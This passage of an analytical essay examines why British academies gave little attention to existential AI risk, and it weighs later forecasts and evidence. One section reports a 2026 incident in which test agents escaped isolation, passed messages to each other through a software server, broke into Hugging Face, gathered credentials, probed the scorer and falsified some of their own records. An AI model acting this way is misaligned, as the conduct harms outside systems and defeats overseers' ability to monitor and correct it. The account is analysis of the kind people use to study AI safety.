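- Already fellows in January 2015: Rees, Hawking, Price, Margaret Boden FBA and Geoffrey Hinton FRS, a pioneer of neural networks who gave much stronger warnings years later.
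- Elected to the Royal Society in 2018: Hassabis and Elon Musk.

This is not a complete list, since thousands of other people signed.

The signatories asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial as it became more capable. In their words, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask for a pause, a ban or new laws. A longer document accompanied the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), and gave examples of useful projects in economics, law, ethics and computer science. It divided the technical work into four problems:

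- Verification: did the engineers build the system correctly?
- Validity: does a system that meets its specification still behave in ways nobody wanted?
- Security: can outsiders tamper with it?
- Control: if the engineers got something wrong, can people still correct the system once it is running?

The first three problems are familiar to anyone who builds software for aircraft or banks. The fourth is the closest to Bostrom's concern, but it also arises with ordinary machines, such as a trading program that loses money faster than its owners can stop it. On 15 January Musk gave $10 million for grants for this kind of research.

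The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", which helps explain how Boden could sign it although she called the singularity nonsense. Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, also signed. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wanted research on safe and useful AI, but weak evidence that they feared for human survival. For the same reason, either academy could have backed the research without taking a position on superintelligence.

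The letter came four months before the Royal Society's conference on machine learning and ten months before its policy project. At least two of the 14 members of the project's working group knew about the proposals, because Boden and Hassabis had signed the letter.

### The channels the fellows used

The fellows made their case mostly through bodies and publications that they or their allies controlled, or as individuals in the press.

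- University centres. Rees and Price had CSER, which Hawking and Boden advised. Price was also academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Hawking spoke at its opening in 2016.
- Books. Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003, long before Bostrom's book, and *On the Future* in 2018. He discussed the second in interviews such as the Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018).
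- Lectures and journalism. Rees gave his 2014 lecture at Harvard before it appeared in the *New Statesman*. Rees (2017), in *Watching the doomsday clock together*, urged scientists to join forces against global catastrophes.
- Parliament. Rees has sat in the House of Lords since 2005 as a crossbencher, a member without a party, according to Gresham College's *Professor Lord Rees of Ludlow FRS*. This gave him direct access to legislators, whom most fellows could reach only through a committee inquiry or a letter.
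- Commissions. Rees served on the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, for which Rees (2013), in *We must guard against global catastrophes*, argued that society must prepare for the risks of an interconnected world.
- Industry. Hassabis could influence how his own company developed AI, which was more direct power over the technology than any of the others had.

Rees also said in Vision's *X-Risks and Human Destiny* that scientists had to put pressure on politicians. An academy is well suited to this because it already has regular contact with government. The Leverhulme Centre provided the closest link, through AI Narratives, but that project did not study how to control AI.

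Rees and Hassabis were in a good position to ask for more. Rees had been president when the Society published its geoengineering report in 2009, so he knew it could examine a speculative technology. Hassabis could raise AGI directly with the machine learning working group. But the open letter contains no request to either academy, and Rees made none when he spoke about AI in his 2019 address. No other public statement described here is known to include one. The fellows may still have asked, since a conversation with a member of Council or a comment on a draft report would normally remain private.

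## Why the academies set existential risk aside

Neither academy seems to have explained publicly why existential risk played so little part in its work on AI. Six explanations are plausible: the period the academies chose to study, the evidence and agreement they required, the people they appointed, fear of a public backlash, government demand for advice on growth, and the existence of university centres that already worked on the subject. Several may be true. Demand for advice on growth has the most support, because it fits both the question the Royal Society set itself in 2015 and the recommendations it made in 2017. Most of the evidence concerns the Royal Society, since the British Academy addressed AI mainly through joint projects on data and work.

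### The Royal Society knew about the argument

The Society had heard the case for long-term risk before its project began, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why it set the subject aside. Bostrom was one of 13 speakers at its machine learning conference in May 2015. He called for a new field of research on the control problem, which he thought would need leading mathematicians and computer scientists from universities and industry. He also reported a survey in which half of the leading AI experts believed that human-level machine intelligence could arrive by 2050. Hassabis told the same audience how DeepMind was trying to build AGI.

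The Royal Society issued its report on the conference in December 2015, a month after it launched the machine learning project. One of the questions in the summary is how to avoid "the existential threats posed by an artificial 'superintelligence'" with non-human goals. Four of the conference's speakers and organisers then joined the project's working group: Hassabis, the entrepreneur Hermann Hauser, and the computer scientists Zoubin Ghahramani and Nick Jennings.

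Hauser and his co-organiser, Robert Ghanea-Hercock of BT, wrote the foreword. They acknowledged a heated public debate about the challenges future AI might pose to humanity, and they did not argue that the worry was mistaken. But they thought it important to "also focus on the real-world value and economic benefits" of the technology, and the rest of the foreword is about medicine, skills and investment.

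The 2017 report still touched briefly on the control problem. In a section on "Security and control", the Royal Society wrote mainly about attackers who might take over phones and household appliances. It added that research could address the unintended consequences of machine learning systems and how to design and control them. The recommendation at the end of the chapter lists security, but not control, among the research areas that funders should support.

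### How other public bodies treated superintelligence

Four other bodies examined AI for policymakers in the same period, some under the same constraints as the Society. If one of them discussed superintelligence despite having a short horizon or industry members, that constraint alone cannot explain why the Society did not.

A panel of 17 researchers wrote the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) and summarised it in AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016). On 12 October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, posted long extracts from the White House report in *White House submissions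 and report on AI safety* (2016). The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* (2018) in April 2018.

| Body | How the subject came up | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, September 2016 | The panel discussed it | AI is not an imminent threat to humankind | Nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own, or was likely to soon |
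| White House, October 2016 | Officials discussed it at some length | It should have little effect on current policy | General AI was decades away, and the right policies were almost the same either way |
| Commons committee, October 2016 | Existential-risk researchers sent evidence | Too early for rules across the sector, but scrutiny should begin | Existing AI had narrow roles |
| Lords committee, April 2018 | Existential-risk researchers sent evidence | Apparently set aside | The committee wanted to look beyond eye-catching claims |
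| Royal Society, April 2017 | The Society mentioned AGI when defining AI | AGI was some time away | None |

The entries for the two parliamentary committees are the least certain because they rely on statements by the committees' chairs and on outside comment, which carry less weight than a report that all the members agreed on. The source for the first entry is Tania Mathias, the acting chair of the Commons committee. In Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*, she said that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*, though science fiction was "slowly becoming science fact". WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) includes the same statement. The committee had heard from specialists in existential risk. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, it cited evidence from Owen Cotton-Barratt,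 a research fellow at the institute.

The Lords committee had also heard the argument. The Entrepreneurs Network's opinion piece *Artificial Intelligence?* complains that the peers may have left the risks for another report, although the Future of Humanity Institute's written evidence was explicit about long-term safety. In PoliticsHome's *The future of Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's chairman contrasted Elon Musk's fears with Mark Zuckerberg's enthusiasm, then explained that the committee had looked beyond what was eye-catching. SCL's article about the report, *AI*, similarly cites Hawking's and Musk's warnings as context.

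The AI100 panel was the most dismissive. It wrote in its overview that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". Its main verdict, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* (2016), was narrower, finding no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat. The AI100 (2016) slides give this verdict under a heading about the "Rise of the Machines". But Bostrom had not claimed that the threat was imminent, so the panel answered an easier question than his.

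White House officials gave a better argument. They thought a government should do almost exactly the same things for the time being whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified, so they did not try to decide. Research on how to test AI systems, for example, is useful if superintelligence never arrives and even more useful if it does, so ministers can fund it without settling the question.

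This reasoning fails for any policy worth adopting only if the fears are justified, such as a licence to train very capable systems. The word "almost" left room for exceptions, but officials did not name any. They also recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, and thought prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted only the line that long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy, so its readers could easily have missed the other two points.

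Officials also asked researchers how a government would know that AGI was approaching. Some suggested watching for systems that succeed at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that can do all the housework. Others would look for one method that did the work of several, or for solutions to particular technical problems. The problem they mentioned most was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one area to another.

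The Royal Society had much the same information. At its 2015 conference, Hassabis had named transfer learning as the next step towards AGI, and in 2017 the Society listed the difficulty of transferring ideas between problems as a limitation of machine learning. It could have told ministers to watch for progress in transfer learning without mentioning extinction. The Society also cited AI100's report in a passage on robotics in 2017, so it knew that at least one panel had given a view on superhuman machines.

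### Grey goo and the 2004 nanotechnology report

The Society had dealt with a speculative catastrophe before it published on geoengineering in 2009. In 2003 the government asked it and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, which manipulates matter on the scale of molecules. The Prince of Wales had spoken about it that year, and newspapers had responded with headlines about "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-replicating robots might consume the planet. A member of the study's working group wrote in Physics World that hardly a week went by without another scare story or a newly announced breakthrough.

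The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) summarises a workshop from the study at which many participants thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some experts were more worried that nanotubes and other tiny particles might harm people's health in unpredictable ways. This concern became a main theme of the final report, published on 29 July 2004. According to the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the two academies called for research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and for regulation to control exposure to them.

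An academy can therefore mention a speculative catastrophe, give a reason for setting it aside, and spend the rest of its time on nearer dangers. In 2003, one sentence was enough to set such a catastrophe aside. The Society could not have reused the 2003 reason for AGI, because nobody had a physical argument against AGI. The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible. To dismiss AGI as briefly, the Society would have needed a different reason, such as evidence that researchers were very far from building it, and experts disagreed about that.

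### The time horizon

The Society's short horizon of 5 to 10 years is not enough to explain why its project did not discuss existential risk, because other studies with short horizons addressed the longer term. AI100's panel looked 15 years ahead, at life in a typical North American city in 2030, and still gave its view on superhuman machines. White House officials were mainly concerned with policy for the near to medium term, but wrote several paragraphs on the subject. The Society itself set up a conference series in 2015 to cover the challenges of the next decade, and the first conference report has a section on the longer-term future.

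A short horizon is also a poor reason to leave out slow research. In 2017 the Society described how modern machine learning had developed from simple neural networks first proposed in the 1940s and 1950s. Research on the control problem might also take decades, so a plan for the next ten years was a sensible place to recommend starting it.

The horizon probably made it easier to leave existential risk out, since anyone who raised it could be told that it was beyond the project's scope. But the Society chose that horizon, and its reasons for doing so still need explaining. Scoping papers from 2015 would show whether the Science Policy Committee considered a longer period and, if so, why it decided against one.

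### The standard of evidence and the need for agreement

A mixed panel that has to agree on a text is likely to avoid contested claims or word them loosely. For example, the Society wrote in its 2017 report that AGI was some time away, and the academies repeated this vague statement in their review of AI and work. Boden and Hassabis could both accept it, although they disagreed about whether human-level AI was a realistic goal. They would have found it much harder to agree on a date or a probability.

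The wider field was divided as well. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. Another professional group, the ACM Special Interest Group on Artificial Intelligence, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. But the White House report also cited a survey of AI researchers in which 80% expected human-level AI eventually, half thought there was at least an even chance of it by 2040, and most expected it to surpass people in the end.

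The Society's report did cover other disputed subjects, however. It gave about eight pages to the future of work, while acknowledging that forecasts of how machine learning would affect jobs differed substantially. The working group could have treated AGI similarly, but more briefly, by setting out what experts believed and why they differed.

The Society also applied its evidence requirement unevenly. It gave a source for the number of transistors on a computer chip but none for its statement that AGI was some time away.

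Even so, the need for agreement best explains the vague wording. Earlier drafts would show whether the passage on AGI was ever longer, and the reviewers' comments would show whether anyone questioned it. One of the four reviewers, Tom Simpson, taught philosophy and public policy at Oxford, so someone trained in philosophy read the report before Council approved it.

### Expertise and industry ties

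The working group was mostly statisticians and computer scientists, along with a lawyer, a mathematician and others. None of its members worked mainly on existential risk. As might be expected, the group generally wrote well about data and methods and said little about controlling much more capable machines.

But relevant expertise was close at hand. In his evidence to the White House, Bostrom proposed four research topics that he thought were ready for funding:

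- Scalable oversight: how to make a system behave as intended when people can rarely check its work.
- Interruptibility: how to build a system that has no incentive to resist when people stop it.
- Reward hacking: how to prevent a system from taking its goal too literally and finding a destructive shortcut.
- Value learning: how a system can work out what people want when they do not tell it directly and do not always behave rationally.

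The Future of Humanity Institute had recently worked on interruptibility with DeepMind, so Hassabis could have told the working group about ongoing technical research on the control problem.

The group's ties to industry grew while it worked. When the project began, only Hassabis and Hauser, a co-founder of an investment firm, had listed posts in business. Yee-Whye Teh joined DeepMind in August 2016, Lawrence joined Amazon that September, and Ghahramani became chief scientist of Uber in March 2017. When the report came out in April, five of the 14 members had posts in companies. The report's appendix gives the members' names and posts but not the conflicts of interest they declared.

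The Society advised against governance structures for machine learning as such. This suited technology companies, which usually want to avoid restrictive rules. But the Commons committee, made up of MPs, also thought it too early for regulation across the sector, so people could reach this view without any commercial interest in it.

It is harder to predict what companies would have wanted an academy to write about extinction. They might prefer silence, because talk of extinction could lead to regulation. They might also like the subject, because it makes their technology sound powerful. The responses that the White House received from business were mixed:

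- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of what AI was.
- Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for research on systems that learn what their users value, so that the field would not have to react to serious problems later.
- Alex Kozak of X, formerly Google X, supported work on side effects, oversight and systems that cheat to reach their goals.
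- Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

The evidence that DeepMind influenced the Society is similarly mixed. DeepMind supported the You and AI lectures, and none of the announced lectures was about long-term risk. But Hassabis had signed the 2015 open letter on AI safety research and had talked about AGI at the Society's own conference, so he was more willing to discuss the subject in public than the Society was in its reports. The lectures also began a year after the 2017 report, so DeepMind's support for them could have influenced the report only if the company and the Society had started discussing that support much earlier.

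Company connections did not stop AI100's panel from discussing superhuman machines either, though they may have helped to make its verdict reassuring. The panel's members included Ece Kamar of Microsoft and Rodney Brooks, who was then at Rethink Robotics.

Industry may therefore have influenced the Society, particularly its advice about regulation, but this does not convincingly explain the Society's silence on extinction. The members' declarations of interest, the minutes of their meetings and the Society's agreement with DeepMind would be better evidence.

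### Fear of another backlash like the one over GM crops

In the late 1990s many British shoppers and supermarkets rejected genetically modified food. Scientists who remembered this had reason to worry that a frightening story could turn people against a useful technology. If the same worry shaped the academies' work on AI, we would expect them to have written often about public confidence and avoided subjects that might alarm people.

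The Royal Society often wrote about public confidence. It hoped that sharing the benefits of machine learning would help avoid "a potentially substantial backlash". At an event in November 2017, Claire Craig, its director of science policy, showed a slide with the title of a 2014 report by the government's chief scientific adviser, *Innovation: managing risk, not avoiding it*.

Concern about trust also influenced which research the Society recommended. It chose areas such as privacy and fairness partly because progress in them would address public worries. Extinction was not a main concern in the Ipsos MORI dialogues, so research to prevent it would have done little for public confidence in the near future. This may be why the Society dropped control from its final list.

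The connection with GM crops is more speculative. The Society did not mention them when it warned of a backlash, and the best evidence that it had been drawn into the dispute over them comes from a hostile source. In *Nanotech report raises red flags*, an article for the campaign group Corporate Watch, Thomas (2004) accused the Society of running "a spin unit defending GM foods" for Tony Blair's government. He thought ministers had expected the same help with nanotechnology, but he conceded that the 2004 report identified many risks and called for more regulation.

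His concession counts against the idea that the Society kept quiet because it feared a backlash. The nanotechnology study took place much closer to the GM dispute than the machine learning project did, yet the academies responded to public alarm by discussing it. They could have done the same for AI, since newspapers had already reported warnings from Hawking and Musk. A worried organisation may try to calm a fear or avoid mentioning it, and interviews with Craig and her colleagues would be the best way to learn whether they considered that choice.

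### Government demand for advice on growth

The machine learning project was supposed to investigate the technology's potential "and the barriers to realising that potential". A working group that starts from this question will take a danger seriously if it could slow the adoption of machine learning. Public distrust and a shortage of skilled staff are both barriers of this kind. Existential risk is a possible reason not to realise some of the potential at all, so it would have fitted the question badly even if the Society had looked 50 years ahead.

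If the Society was trying to meet demand from government, we should expect its recommendations to match policies that ministers were already working on. Many of them did:

- Treat machine learning as a key technology in the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which supported research of value to industry.
- Give machine learning priority when allocating the extra PhD places announced in the spring 2017 budget, of which the Society expected about 1,000.
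- Consider paying for new master's courses in machine learning.
- Keep immigration policy open to people with scientific skills.
- Make sure that advisers to small businesses understand the value of data.

The Society also hoped that machine learning would help close the productivity gap between the United Kingdom and other countries. It had organised the 2015 conference through its science and industry programme, so the economic emphasis dated from the beginning.

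Advice of this kind had a good chance of being followed because a department or funding body could act on each item. It is not obvious who in government would have acted on a recommendation about superintelligence. The Society therefore had a reason to prefer subjects on which someone would take its advice, even if no minister ever asked it to avoid the others.

But governments that want growth can also ask about risk. The Obama administration called for long-term investment in AI and also held a workshop on safety and control before publishing its view of superintelligence. In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists written evidence from the Royal Society and a joint submission from the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute, so Parliament was willing to receive evidence about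 both growth and risk.

The nanotechnology study also shows that the Society did not simply tell ministers what they wanted to hear. Ministers had commissioned it during a public scare, which gave the academies a reason to address grey goo. The Society launched the machine learning project itself, and nobody outside it could insist that the working group respond to Hawking or Bostrom.

Demand for advice on growth better explains what the Society emphasised than why it did not include even a paragraph on existential risk. A short passage like the one from the White House would not have weakened the recommendations on skills or data. Letters between the Society and government departments in 2015 would show whether officials influenced the wording of the project's question.

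### University centres that already worked on the subject

The academies may have thought they could leave long-term AI risk to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, which were already studying it when the machine learning project began. But they do not seem to have said so or directed officials to the centres, as we might expect if that were their reason. They did do something similar in 2018, when they predicted that the Ada Lovelace Institute would look further ahead than the government's new centre for data ethics.

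The centres did not need the academies to reach Parliament. Simon Beard of CSER sent written evidence to the Lords committee on AI with help from several colleagues, and the Leverhulme Centre made a submission written largely by its executive director, Stephen Cave. Both men later gave evidence on technology to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. Price responded to the White House's request for information, telling officials how I. J. Good had tried to estimate the economic value of an ultraintelligent machine, using the economist John Maynard Keynes as his measure of productive brainpower.

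However, when universities already study a subject, academies usually rely on that research rather than avoid the subject. Many university departments were working on machine learning when the Royal Society took it up, and their researchers supplied much of the Society's evidence. Legislators also know that CSER exists to study threats to human survival, so they may suspect it of overstating them. An academy panel of scientists and philosophers from other fields, with no stake in the answer, would have been easier to trust.

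The specialists did not always press the point themselves. Beard began his evidence with the benefits of AI. Bostrom appeared before the Lords committee but did not go into the risks, according to the Entrepreneurs Network. When the Lords debated the committee's report in November 2018, Rees raised facial recognition, fake videos and the growing power of internet companies. He also pointed to a report on the malicious use of AI by researchers including colleagues at Cambridge and Oxford, and noted that it focused on the near term (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018).

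Academy staff who followed this evidence could have concluded that even the specialists considered near-term problems the right subject for policy. Reading the Future of Humanity Institute's written submission would have corrected that impression. Rees and Price are best placed to say whether they ever privately asked either academy to do more, and what answer they got.

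## Where the two sides disagree, and how later events bear on it

Defenders of the near-term focus and the fellows who wanted more attention to long-term risk disagreed about how soon very capable AI would come, whether anyone could give useful advice before it existed, whether focusing on extinction distracts from present harms, and whether an academy report would have changed anything. Later events bear on all four questions, but nobody could have known about them in 2017. A decision can be reasonable when made and still turn out badly, so the evidence available at the time matters too.

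### How soon very capable AI would come

Boden thought human-level AI would probably never arrive, while DeepMind was trying to build it. The academies wrote only that it was some time away. The Royal Society's April 2017 report covered the period 5 to 10 years ahead, from April 2022 to April 2027.

The surveys that Bostrom reported in 2014 imply roughly a 21% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2027, if we draw a straight line between the median answers for 2022 and 2040. The Society could reasonably expect not to see such a machine in the period it was considering. But a one in five chance of something so important deserved at least a paragraph, unless the forecasts were worthless, as Lawrence suspected.

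OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton FRS, who had signed the 2015 open letter, left Google and told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. One of his reasons was that copies of a digital model can share whatever any of them learns, which people cannot do. Lawrence had drawn a more reassuring conclusion from the same difference between machines and people.

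Hinton has since gone further and was among the initial signatories of a call to prohibit superintelligence, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). His change of view shows that a leading expert could come to think his own estimate was wrong by decades, which is a reason to distrust confident statements from 2017 that AGI was distant. It does not prove that his new forecast is right.

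More fellows of the Royal Society raised concerns about AI in 2026. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members wrote to Sir Paul Nurse, the Society's president, according to the organisers' notice, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* said that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* quotes their view that the best models now work at the level of top human mathematicians in many parts of mathematics. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained that mathematicians could judge this for themselves, without relying on the companies' publicity.

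The signatories then inferred that the models were probably about as strong in cybersecurity, weapons control and biology. Three months earlier, more than 150 other mathematicians had warned against similar reasoning in the Leiden Declaration, which The Straits Times covered on its release in June (*Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*). They complained that companies misleadingly treat particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. The declaration came before OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. The claimed result bears on the models' mathematical ability, but evidence about their skill in other fields has to come from those fields.

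Forecasts still differ widely. At a summit in September 2026, Demis Hassabis said that AGI could be only a few years away, according to Nairametrics' *King Charles asks AI executives to urgently consider risks of AI* (2026). The same month, the Alan Turing Institute reported a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent systems would emerge within five years. NDTV's headline, *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years*, presents this as a forecast about loss of control, but the sentence quoted in the article is only about when such systems might exist.

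The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasting), collected much later dates. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Each group thought that assumption was about 80% likely to be true. Under the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, so their overall estimate was roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

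These experts are more cautious than the respondents in Bostrom's surveys, who gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. The difference may come from the institute's definition of AGI, which required a machine to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could fall short of that and still be hard to control.

Narrower questions will have answers sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The result will show which group predicted software progress best, though that group could still be wrong about AGI.

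### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running programs. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a server that supplied them with software, then used the same server to reach the internet. Many were stuck on their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the messages.

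METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, sent three people to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they acted as though the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

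The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. They also gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information, but wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

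People had chances to stop the agents earlier. The first message dates from 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of the activity later that month. But the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board, and OpenAI did not begin to stop the tests until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals.

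OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing personally for Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last warning people get. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. This milder view is compatible with Bostrom's argument, because his paperclip machine does harm without intending to.

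Some of the agents' behavior resembles the third step of that argument, in which machines with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources. OpenAI found that some agents stopped their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group. Falsifying records resembles the fourth step, since it would make a fault harder for overseers to find.

However, the incident is evidence that a company can lose control of its agents for weeks, not that AI will cause human extinction. It makes it harder to argue that control problems are purely hypothetical. But OpenAI could still stop the tests and isolate the main model once its staff understood the problem. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had given them a hacking task with weakened safeguards. For a similar failure to threaten human survival, a system would have to be able to stop people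 from correcting it, keep its advantage over everyone who opposed it, and pursue something that people could not survive. Nobody has observed such a system, and the incident provides little evidence about how likely one is.

### Whether useful advice was possible before such systems existed

Lawrence doubted that anyone could give good advice about a technology whose form was still unknown, while Bostrom expected some problems to arise in almost any form of advanced AI.

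The incident supports Bostrom on one important point. OpenAI names reward hacking as a primary driver of the attack, and Bostrom had proposed it to the White House in 2016 as one of four research topics. OpenAI illustrates the problem with work from about a decade ago, in which a program that learned to play a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race. An academy panel in 2017 could have described this problem and given a working example without predicting when AGI would arrive.

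But a decade's notice did not prevent the failure, even though OpenAI had invested heavily in finding and fixing such shortcuts. Its later analysis showed that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced the behavior.

Lawrence was also right that nobody could foresee the details. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, two months after the Society's report. A panel that had tried to write detailed rules for advanced AI that spring would probably have had game-playing programs or robots in mind, not hundreds of language-based agents that leave notes for each other on a software server.

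Early technical work could still be useful. Also in June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They tested it on simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT follow instructions. The method was an attempt at value learning, another of Bostrom's four topics, and it worked on systems that did not exist when the research began. Someone worried about AI could reply that the method also made chatbots much easier to sell and so sped up the race to build more capable ones.

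Advice about institutions depends even less on the form of the technology. Wijk and colleagues could investigate the incident only because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could cover. They acknowledged that the possibility of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions. Air accident investigators in Britain do not need an airline's invitation. In 2017 the academies could have recommended a similar arrangement for serious failures of AI systems, whether the system was a driverless car or something far more capable.

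Tracing the origins of the methods that companies now use to monitor and restrain their models would give a fuller answer. If most of them came from research done before 2017, and tests show that they reduce failures, early advice to fund such research would have been valuable. If engineers invented nearly all of them after large language models appeared, Lawrence's case for waiting looks much better. On the evidence available in 2017, a small research programme was defensible because it would have cost little, but detailed regulation of superintelligence was not.

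### Whether attention to extinction crowds out present harms

Lawrence feared that images of Armageddon would distract people from urgent problems, and the Royal Society warned in 2023 that hype might do the same. The opposing view is that people can worry about more than one thing. In 2017 neither side had experimental evidence.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news items about AI's existential risk, five about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or five about its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines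 in the style of *The New York Times* so that the items would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome, the likelihood of the outcome within ten years, and its impact if it occurred. The existential items raised concern about existential risk, increasing the capability rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same items' effect on ratings of immediate harms. The last column is the chance of a difference at least this large if the items had no effect, corrected for the testing of many hypotheses at once.

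| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential items | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First (US) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third (US) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third (US) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second (US and UK) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third (US) | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second (US and UK) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
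| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third (US) | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If existential risk crowded out present harms, most of these changes would be negative. Only one is, and it disappeared when the third study repeated the measurement. However, the negative result came from the only study that included the British public. Participants in the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever items they had read.

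The experiments are good evidence about what people worry about after reading a few headlines, but weaker evidence about what an academy or government does. A participant can give two risks the same high rating, while an official who spends a day on one has a day less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the results as evidence against distraction among individuals but describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators as unsettled. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide harms that researchers have already documented.

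The 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park provides some evidence about governments. Ministers limited it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems, and the UK government's discussion paper left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Attention to advanced AI did push other subjects off the main agenda, but officials noticed and arranged other meetings to cover them, including one with the British Academy. *Possibilities of AI for the public good*, the Academy's summary of that meeting, gives this as the reason for holding it. We would need to know how much influence these meetings had to judge whether they made up for the loss.

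Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by making their products seem powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and finds the causal ones doubtful. Investment and fear both rose after ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT may have caused both. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

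The two kinds of risk may also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated misinformation weakened a country's response to a pandemic, work against misinformation would address both kinds of risk. The paper describes possible mechanisms but does not estimate how large their effects would be. The overlap is also only partial, because a system that was perfectly fair and protected privacy could still have the wrong goal.

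A House of Lords committee took a middle position. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it considered fears about human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

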